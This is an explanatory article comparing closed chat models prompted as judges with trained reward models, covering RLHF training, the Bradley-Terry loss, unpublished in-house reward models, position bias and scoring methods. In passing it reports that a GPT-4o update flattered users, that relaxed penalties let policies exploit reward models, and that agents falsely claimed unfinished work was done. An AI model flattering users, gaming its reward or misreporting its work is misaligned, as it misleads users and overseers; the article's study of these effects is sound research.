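# Closed chat models as zero-shot reward models, compared with reward models trained on preference data

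## What is a reward model, and how can a chat model serve as one?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models to write higher-scoring responses. Most reward models are themselves language models, further trained on records of which responses people preferred. A general chat model can do something similar without this extra training if it is shown two responses and asked which is better. Many of the strongest chat models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the provider's product or programming interface (API) and cannot see the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who trains language models has reason to care whether a closed model ranks responses as well as a purpose-built reward model, because using a closed model means paying for API calls,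 while building a reward model usually requires a large collection of human judgments.

### Preference data and the three steps of training

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with executive orders, treaty amendments and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. That further training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step procedure whose second step is training a reward model.

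*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the procedure to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, instruction tuning, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. In the second step, the contractors ranked model-generated responses to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The third step needed no human labels. The tuned model, now called the policy, wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Contractors afterwards preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT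 to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The second step produces preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two or more responses and a note of which response somebody preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, because a single ranking yields many pairs (six from four responses, 36 from nine). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, describes the usual end product as a set of trios, each with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

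Preference data are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on comparisons from four of five groups of these contractors predicted those four groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. So a reward model that mispredicts a quarter of its labels may do about as well as another person would.

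Preference labels also need not come from people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that first benchmark, lists checks against known answers and the judgments of other language models as further sources. A "trained reward model" may therefore have learned indirectly from a chat model's judgments, which makes the contrast between the two approaches less sharp.

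### From comparisons to a single number

Preference data record which of two responses is better, while PPO needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

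P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

An item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times in three. Now write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁):

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps a difference of zero to a probability of one half. If a reward model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that a labeller would prefer the first response 69% of the time.

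Fitting the reward model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the average over all pairs of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss on that pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller chose the response that scored 1.2, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeller chose the other response. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

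The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability of 0.69 and the same loss, so a score of 1.2 on its own is neither good nor bad. Developers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper that applied the three steps to summaries of Reddit posts, shifted the finished reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions* follows this approach. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. The same score may therefore not mean the same thing on two different prompts, but this does not affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt.

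A trained reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. A language model processes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position. Its last layer normally converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The replacement, a linear head, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The head usually uses the hidden state at the last token, because the model runs from left to right and has processed the whole response only at that point. In *Learning to summarize*, the head began with random weights and was attached to a model that could already write summaries, so nearly everything the reward model could use at the start came from that model. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter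 reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

### Asking a chat model instead

The idea of using a chat model instead of a trained reward model came from work on grading chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key and for which human votes are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, as the grader. They expected this to work because such models have often been trained with RLHF and so already lean towards what people like. A closed chat model may therefore reflect some of its provider's preference data, even though nobody outside the provider has seen that data.

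The MT-Bench benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The judging prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge between two assistants' answers to a user's question. The model should consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and should not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect its verdict. It must first write a short comparison, then give its verdict in a fixed format as A, B, or C for a tie. In one example from the MT-Bench paper, the user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. GPT-4 preferred the assistant that explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment over the one that repeated phrases about the money supply. It wrote that the latter's answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples.

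Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. In judging the chatbots of 2023, then, GPT-4 agreed with a typical expert about as often as another expert did. They also tried a second prompt that shows the model a single answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 10, which is closer to what a reward model does.

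A chat model used in this way, with no training for the task, is a prompted judge. "Zero-shot" usually means working without such training or worked examples. Papers use different names for these models. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training better judges, uses "LLM-as-a-judge" only for prompted models, while *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal preferences, calls them "general-purpose generative reward models". Both papers also distinguish an intermediate category, the trained judge, which is a language model fine-tuned to write an assessment and then a verdict.

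A reward model scores each response separately and returns only a number, whereas a chat model prompted as a pairwise judge reads both responses and returns text, including reasons that a person can check. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests both kinds, therefore counts the response with the higher score as the reward model's choice. The judge's criteria are in its prompt, so a developer who wants more weight on safety can rewrite a sentence there. Making the same change to a reward model would probably require new preference data.

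Reward models and chat models are also trained for different purposes. A reward model is trained only to predict the choices of a particular set of labellers, so it learns their tastes and their mistakes. A chat model is trained to answer users, and its skill at judging is a by-product. According to *RightDiff*, prompted judges have broad world knowledge but are prone to "stylistic shortcuts" because they follow no structured procedure for evaluating. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns judging websites by operating them, describes a practical trade-off in which an off-the-shelf judge brings the abilities of the best available models without any data collection, while a reward model trained on enough examples from the same domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

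A judge costs more to run than a reward model because it does more computation per response. A reward model processes the prompt and response in a single pass. A judge processes the prompt, the instructions and usually two responses, then generates an explanation one token at a time. The difference grows with the number of responses if the judge compares every pair. For 16 responses, a reward model needs 16 passes, while a pairwise judge makes 120 comparisons, or 240 if it sees each pair in both orders, as *LegalRewardBench* does to offset judges' bias towards one position. Rating each response separately takes only 16 judgments, but the judge still writes an explanation for each.

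An outsider can get a preference from a closed chat model only by asking for one in a prompt. The alternative, a linear head, needs access to the model's hidden state, but a chat API returns text.

### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score does not usually go to the policy unaltered. *Learning to summarize* used

R = r − β log(π / π₀)

where r is the score, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the policy gave it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The second term keeps the policy from drifting into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores mean little. The precaution has a basis in evidence: when the researchers relaxed the penalty far enough, people liked the summaries less and less while the predicted reward stayed high.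 This use asks the most of a reward, since training needs a fresh score for every response the policy samples.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to generate 16 responses to each test question in mathematics, coding, factual recall and other areas. They then graded the response each reward model scored highest as the answer. Best-of-N only requires picking the best response, so a judge that can compare responses but not score them could also be used.

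The remaining use is labelling data. A developer can run a reward model or a judge over many responses to discard the poor ones, or to record which of two is better and so create new preference data. These pairs can train another reward model, or train a policy directly through methods such as direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. According to Lambert, many developers began labelling data with prompted judges instead of reward models after seeing how well the judges did in evaluation. The *RightDiff* experiments compared the two by aligning the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with preferences from several sources, including ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o and scores from two trained reward models.

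Lambert's textbook says that language models used as judges, including those trained for the purpose, "tend to be behind existing reward models" on benchmarks of how well they rank responses. He takes this as a sign that reward modelling still matters for RLHF. Some later leaderboards don't fit that conclusion well. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) reported that a closed chat model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, topped RewardBench 2 at launch. However, the revised RewardBench 2 paper ranks a trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters first and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether models can tell if an AI agent operating a computer has succeeded. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 leads its list of 27 reference judges, but these are all general models, and the researchers' own trained reward models are listed separately.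 Researchers still dispute whether Lambert's conclusion holds, and for which kinds of response.

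## What can be compared when a provider's own reward models are unpublished?

Published comparisons of prompted judges and trained reward models cover only models that outsiders can run. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have the reward models they used to train their own chat models, and they do not release these. Three ranking accuracies therefore matter, each being the share of test items on which a model puts the response labelled best on top:

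- A is the accuracy of a provider's closed chat model when someone prompts it to judge.
- B is the accuracy of the best public trained reward model.
- C is the accuracy of the provider's in-house reward model, the one it used to train that chat model.

Anyone can test how well a closed chat model ranks responses by paying for API calls, and can test a public reward model by downloading its weights. Comparing those results is enough for a developer choosing between the two. Only the provider can test its unpublished reward model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ranks responses better than the chat model it helped to train, or better than public reward models do.

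Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed judge ranks 850 of 1,000 test pairs correctly and the best public reward model ranks 900 correctly. B − A is then 5 percentage points. Three different values of C fit this result equally well:

| In-house accuracy (C) | C − A | C − B |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | −3 | −8 |
| 87% | +2 | −3 |
| 93% | +8 | +3 |

Because C − A = (C − B) + (B − A), one trustworthy figure for C would determine both unknown gaps.

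C could be lower than A or B, because a provider won't necessarily switch to the more accurate ranker. Cost also matters, which is partly why OpenAI chose a small reward model for InstructGPT. Providers may also care about different test items. Lambert wrote in *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter Interconnects, that he hears companies mostly check reward models against human judgments from domains similar to their training data. A reward model could do very well on that check and only moderately on a public benchmark.

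### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022

The most detailed accounts of in-house reward models are early ones that describe now-obsolete systems. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave the reward model's size, loss and accuracy in predicting the contractors' choices. Anthropic published similar details in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic trained seven reward models, which it called "preference models", with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, and accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size.

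Anthropic tested these models on a separate set of comparisons that its researchers had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference models reached 86% accuracy, while another group had reported an average of 75% for people. The models made a few of their errors with high confidence. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the models strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle mistakes to one in which the assistant admitted not knowing. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair had high scores, as they do when a well-trained policy produces them. C therefore depends on the test and on the quality of the responses, so even the provider has no single value for it.

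Anthropic also compared C with something close to A. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) compared a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that lacked that training and answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The test had 438 comparisons, about half of them newly written because models already scored well over 90% on the older half. The larger language models did much better when they reasoned step by step first, and slightly better again when the researchers averaged five such attempts. The preference model stayed ahead, but the trend suggested that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with it. This is direct evidence that C − A was positive at one company in 2022 and shrinking as models grew. With only 438 comparisons, however, an accuracy of around 85% has a margin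 of error of about three points in either direction.

The same paper describes an early reward model trained partly on a language model's judgments. To train its next assistant, Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle. It then trained the reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness.

A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts seems able to be more accurate than the judge. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the quality of public datasets labelled by GPT-4 as limited by GPT-4's own 86.0% on RewardBench. But ArmoRM, a small public reward model that *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) classes as trained on GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8% on the benchmark's main sections when the best GPT-4 version scored 85.9%. A likely reason is that training averages over many noisy labels,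 so some of the labeller's random mistakes cancel out. A low A therefore does not imply a low C, even at a provider that labels its preference data with its own chat model.

### What providers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

More recent statements describe the range of reward signals a provider combines, with less detail about individual reward models. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines separately weighted signals from a variety of sources, covering matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other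 changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not describe the primary signal, which may well be a reward model trained on preference data, as in 2022. The company disclosed only that it uses several signals and that their weights matter. If the reward that shaped GPT-4o combined several signals, the accuracy of any one in-house reward model would not fully describe it.

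A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described one of the smaller signals, the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the company traced the habit to this reward. Staff compared responses to the same training task with and without the two words. OpenAI reports that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for responses with the words. Users had also noticed the goblins, but only OpenAI could check which reward had scored them higher. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a ranking accuracy for any signal.

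xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new chat model, raises the possibility that A and C are sometimes the same thing. xAI wanted to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, for which there are no answer keys. It used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models", meaning models that think at length and can work through several steps on their own. If xAI simply prompted an existing Grok model, then its in-house reward for these qualities was a prompted judge. If it trained the models further for the job, they were trained judges. The announcement does not name the models or give their accuracy. It does report that users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons, but this measures the finished policy, and many things besides the reward could have contributed.

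### Private entries on a public leaderboard

For a short time in 2024, outsiders could compare scores on the RewardBench leaderboard for reward models that only their providers could run with scores for other models. Lambert and colleagues left the scores for these private models out of their paper "because they are not reproducible". They did include closed chat models acting as judges, which anyone with API access can test again. Lambert said he added closed models to the leaderboard to show the gap that open models needed to close, since he thought good alignment capabilities matter for society.

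In *Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture given on 21 May, Lambert (2024) compared Cohere's two private entries with the best open reward model. The table adds scores from the RewardBench paper and from Wang and colleagues. The average covers the four main sections. One of these, Chat Hard, consists largely of trick questions and near-miss answers.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
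|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere in-house, March 2024 | 94.7 | 65.1 | 90.3 | 98.2 | 87.1 |
| Cohere in-house, May 2024 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 97.7 | 89.5 |
| Best open reward model in the lecture | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 |
| ArmoRM (open), by June 2024 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-4 340B reward model, June 2024 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted judge | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
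| Cohere Command R+, prompted judge | 95.1 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 69.7 |

Lambert put Cohere's lead over the best open models at about 2 to 3 points. That fits the May entry, but the March entry only tied with the open model. By 12 June, ArmoRM and NVIDIA's model had both passed Cohere. C − B fell from +2.4 to −2.5 in about three weeks, although Cohere's score did not change.

Command R+ allows a rough estimate of C − A for a single company. It is a Cohere chat model from the same spring, but it is not closed, since its weights are public. As a prompted judge, it matched Cohere's two private reward models on ordinary chat but fell far behind on safety and reasoning, leaving it 17 to 20 points lower overall. Cohere may not have used either reward model to train Command R+, so this only compares products of the same company. The gap also does not carry over to other companies' judges, since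 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between the two Cohere reward models.

Cohere gave no information about the architecture or training of the two reward models. Published scores are also subject to selection, because a provider has little reason to post a poor one. Interconnects reported that Apple, Google, Databricks, Perplexity, NVIDIA and Cohere were confirmed users of RewardBench, so several companies have probably measured in-house models without publishing the results. To address this, Lambert proposed structured access to the companies' closed models, along with private test data that would require them to go to the benchmark's maintainers for a score.

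In 2025 Cohere published much of the missing detail, this time for the reward model behind its chat model Command A. Cohere first trained this Bradley-Terry model on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of other reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. It went through the first set only once, because reward models tended to memorise their data and their performance collapsed on a second pass. The model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. NVIDIA had reached 94.1% with a newer reward model by October 2024, so Cohere's in-house model was also close to the best public ones but slightly behind. These figures come from one mid-sized provider and one benchmark, so little can be inferred from them about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

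### Why the chat model does not reveal its reward model

Since the provider trained the chat model to earn a high reward, it might seem possible to work backwards from the chat model to the reward. In theory it is. If training maximises the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy and π_ref the reference model, which is the policy before this training. β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

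r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how those responses rank. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this formula, so every DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model.

The formula rewards a response for how much more probable it became during training, not for how probable it is now. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of one response from −52 to −40, and that of a second, shorter response to the same prompt from −34 to −30. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the first response ranks higher. But the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely to write the second, so someone who could see only that policy's probabilities would rank the two in the wrong order.

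Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO-trained open models with and without the reference model. Without it, accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 points. The largest drop was for Mixtral 8x7B, from 82.2% to 64.2%. When they used a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

Outsiders have neither of the two probabilities for a closed model. Some chat APIs return probabilities for the tokens in the model's own reply, but the calculation needs the probability of a response that the outsider supplies. It also needs the probability of that response under the reference model, an intermediate version that the provider never released.

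Knowing both probabilities would still not isolate the reward model, because the formula assumes that training reached its optimum and used a single reward, whereas OpenAI combines many. Much besides a reward model can also shape a policy. To make Command A, Cohere trained six specialist versions, some with rewards from automatic code tests, averaged their weights and then polished the merged model in several further rounds.

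Inferring a provider's reward from its model's outputs can be misleading. OpenAI applied its Nerdy personality reward only to responses written in that personality, but mentions of creatures such as goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in other responses. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which responses generated during reinforcement learning were reused as supervised training data. An outsider who saw goblins in ordinary answers might have concluded that OpenAI's general reward favoured them.

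### NVIDIA's reward models as a visible substitute

Outsiders get closest to a large developer's in-house reward model when the developer releases one. NVIDIA released the Nemotron-4 340B reward model in June 2024, and Wang and colleagues describe how they made it. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each response. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.79 after clearer guidelines and filtering that removed about half of all annotations. The final dataset has only 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

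NVIDIA started from its own base model, paid for human ratings on a scale few universities could afford, and used the resulting reward models to align chat models. Other large companies probably do something similar in some respects. The base model mattered, since the same data gave 92.0% on RewardBench with NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model and 88.8% with Meta's Llama 3 70B. A provider with a stronger base model might therefore get a better reward model from similar data. Some providers also have far more data. Meta reported over a million comparisons for Llama 2.

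The substitute is weakest on tasks that a commercial assistant must handle but NVIDIA's data doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their annotators were not qualified to judge them. They also avoided labels from models such as GPT-4, whose terms of use forbid using outputs to build competing models. OpenAI doesn't face this restriction when it labels data with its own models.

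Releasing a reward model also changes the comparison, because the model then counts towards B. If NVIDIA trains its chat models with the reward model it has published, C cannot exceed B for NVIDIA. This is not evidence about C − B at a company that keeps its reward models private, and a company whose reward models are well ahead of the public ones has a commercial reason not to release them.

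## How is a chat model's verdict turned into a comparable score?

To compare a trained reward model with a chat model prompted to act as a judge, researchers give both the same prompts and responses and measure how accurately each ranks the responses. The reward model scores each response, and the highest-scoring one is its choice. In RewardBench 2, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, most items have one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds on such an item if it scores the correct response above the other three. A chat model returns text, so researchers must decide what to ask and how to turn the reply into a choice. These decisions can change its measured accuracy by ten points or more.

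### Picking the best response or rating each one

A judge can compare two responses, pick the best of several, or rate each one from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tried the last two on RewardBench 2. In the ranking procedure, the judge reads the prompt with all four responses and names the best. In the rating procedure, it sees one response at a time and gives each a whole number from 1 to 10, and the researchers treat the four ratings like a reward model's scores. Ai2's published code uses ranking by default, except in a domain of questions with several correct answers, where a prompt can have more than 20 responses and the code always asks for ratings.

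Ratings often tie, and RewardBench 2 gives partial credit when the correct response is tied for first place. Suppose a judge rates four responses 9, 9, 7 and 6. The judge scores 0.5 if the correct response is one of the two rated 9, and 0 otherwise. A three-way tie for first place that includes the correct response scores 0.33, and a four-way tie scores 0.25. This is what the judge would score on average by choosing at random among the tied responses. A judge that rated every response 8 would therefore score 25%, the chance level for four candidates.

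Chance accuracy is 50% on pairs, so accuracies on pairs and on four-response items are not directly comparable. A model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would get all three comparisons on a four-response item right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because a single low score for the correct response can make all three comparisons wrong at once.

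Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, because their scores can take almost any value. Chat models used as judges produce ties far more often, and Malik and colleagues describe the judges' ratings as lacking granularity. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports a tie rate of 20.4% on RewardBench 2 when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated each response once.

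The choice of format can also change which response wins. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings with their own pairwise verdicts, using six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-Chat's ratings agreed with its pairwise verdicts 77.7% of the time on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement was 68.5% and 32.5%. Coarse ratings probably explain part of the disagreement, since two answers rated 8 count as a tie even if the judge would name a winner when shown both. A judge's accuracy in one format is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the other.

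### Position bias

A judge that sees several responses at once may favour one because of its position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where swapping two responses changes which one the judge prefers. The judge is right about such a pair in exactly one of the two orders, so flips do not lower its accuracy if the correct response is equally likely to come first or second, but they can badly distort the result if it is not.

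Suppose a hypothetical judge always picks the first response on 25% of pairs and is right on 90% of the rest. It would score 92.5% (67.5 + 25) if the correct response always came first, and 67.5% if it always came second. Randomizing the order, or averaging over both orders, gives 80%.

Feng and colleagues asked for every comparison in both orders and allowed ties. The table shows how often the two verdicts failed to match.

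| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People (sample of 50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These rates include random variation between replies as well as position bias. The human figures also include disagreement between people, because a different annotator saw each order. The hard set matters more for reward modelling, since in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning all responses to a prompt come from the same policy.

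Studies of other tasks found effects of similar size. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, the eight prompted judges were inconsistent on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best on 24.4%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to name a winner reversed their verdicts on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

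The direction of the bias varies too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in 794 of 908 cases and the first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position there, in 273 of 329 cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response was GPT-4o-mini's most frequent choice on 21 of 29 questions. Researchers therefore cannot measure a judge's bias in one setting and apply the same correction in every other.

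The usual remedy for pairs is to ask in both orders. *MatrixReward* (2026), a method for rewarding open-ended writing, averages the two outcomes and gives each response half a point for a tie, so a verdict that flips with the order also counts as a tie. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a full check would take 24 calls. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) instead shuffles RewardBench 2's four responses before asking for the best. Shuffling needs no extra calls and removes any systematic advantage from position, but each verdict may still depend on the order. Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16% by having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Pooling three strong judges only lowered the inconsistency rate on the hard set from the best judge's 25.0% to 24.5%.

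A judge can also contradict itself across pairs by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. For each question, Feng and colleagues counted how many of the judge's 30 verdicts (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes on average on the hard set. A quarter of the 15 pairs had mismatched verdicts across the two orders, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1. Circular preferences therefore added little. A reward model scores each response separately, so it produces neither mismatched verdicts nor circular preferences.

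Rating responses separately prevents their order from affecting the scores, but other order effects can remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in judges that rate responses against a written rubric. For GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias overall, balancing the order instead of keeping it fixed changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Repeated answers and token probabilities

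Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much randomness is involved. Lambert describes setting it to 0, which should make the model always choose the most likely token, as a common way to make a judge's verdicts more consistent. This doesn't make them fully repeatable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard at temperature 0. Repeating the test moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall score, but each would change a label if a developer used the individual verdicts as preference labels.

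Judges are much more consistent on some questions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of AI agents that had left work unfinished and judged whether each agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to have finished. Over eight repetitions, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. These three categories are fairly clearly defined, whereas "better" often is not, particularly when two responses are close in quality.

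Reward models' scores also vary slightly. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes tests in which a well-implemented reward model's accuracy on 985 pairs rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the researchers processed 20 pairs at a time instead of one. Small rounding differences inside the model can reverse the order of two close scores. A faulty implementation of another model gave five identical copies of a text scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The article concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable on most results, so a one-point gap between two models on a leaderboard may not reflect a real difference.

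Asking a judge the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces noise and produces finer-grained ratings. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains why a single rating loses information. Suppose a judge would rate one response 8 in 60% of attempts and 9 in the rest, and a second response 8 in 60% of attempts and 7 in the rest. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the average ratings are 8.4 and 7.6. An average over eight attempts would usually separate them.

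Some APIs make repetition unnecessary by returning the log-probabilities of the tokens the model considered. *ReGround* (2026) uses these to rank passages by whether they help to answer a reviewer's comment. The model answers A for yes or B for no, and the score is

p(A) = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_B))

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the log-probabilities of the two letters. With values of −0.2 and −1.8, the score is 0.83. The formula equals σ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B), the same function that turns the difference between two reward scores into a probability. It gives a chat model a continuous score from one call, with almost no ties. But an API typically lists only the few likeliest tokens, and one of the letters may be missing. If the judge explains itself first, it has also often settled on an answer by then, which pushes the score close to 0 or 1.

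### Four low-cost improvements on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham measured how far such techniques raise a judge's accuracy. They gave the official rating prompt to GPT-5.4, its mini and nano versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 1,753 RewardBench 2 items, leaving out the domain whose questions have several correct answers. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and set the temperature to 1. They counted every tie as wrong, which RewardBench 2 itself does not do.

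They tested four changes to this procedure:

- **Task-specific criteria.** They added one sentence for each domain to the prompt. For mathematics, for example, it told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They fixed the sentences before collecting any data.
- **Repeated scoring.** The judge rated each response eight times, and the highest average won.
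- **A calibration example.** The prompt included another question from the same domain, with a response and the rating it had received.
- **Escalation.** GPT-5.4 mini rated each response eight times, and the larger GPT-5.4 had more influence on the score where those ratings varied most.

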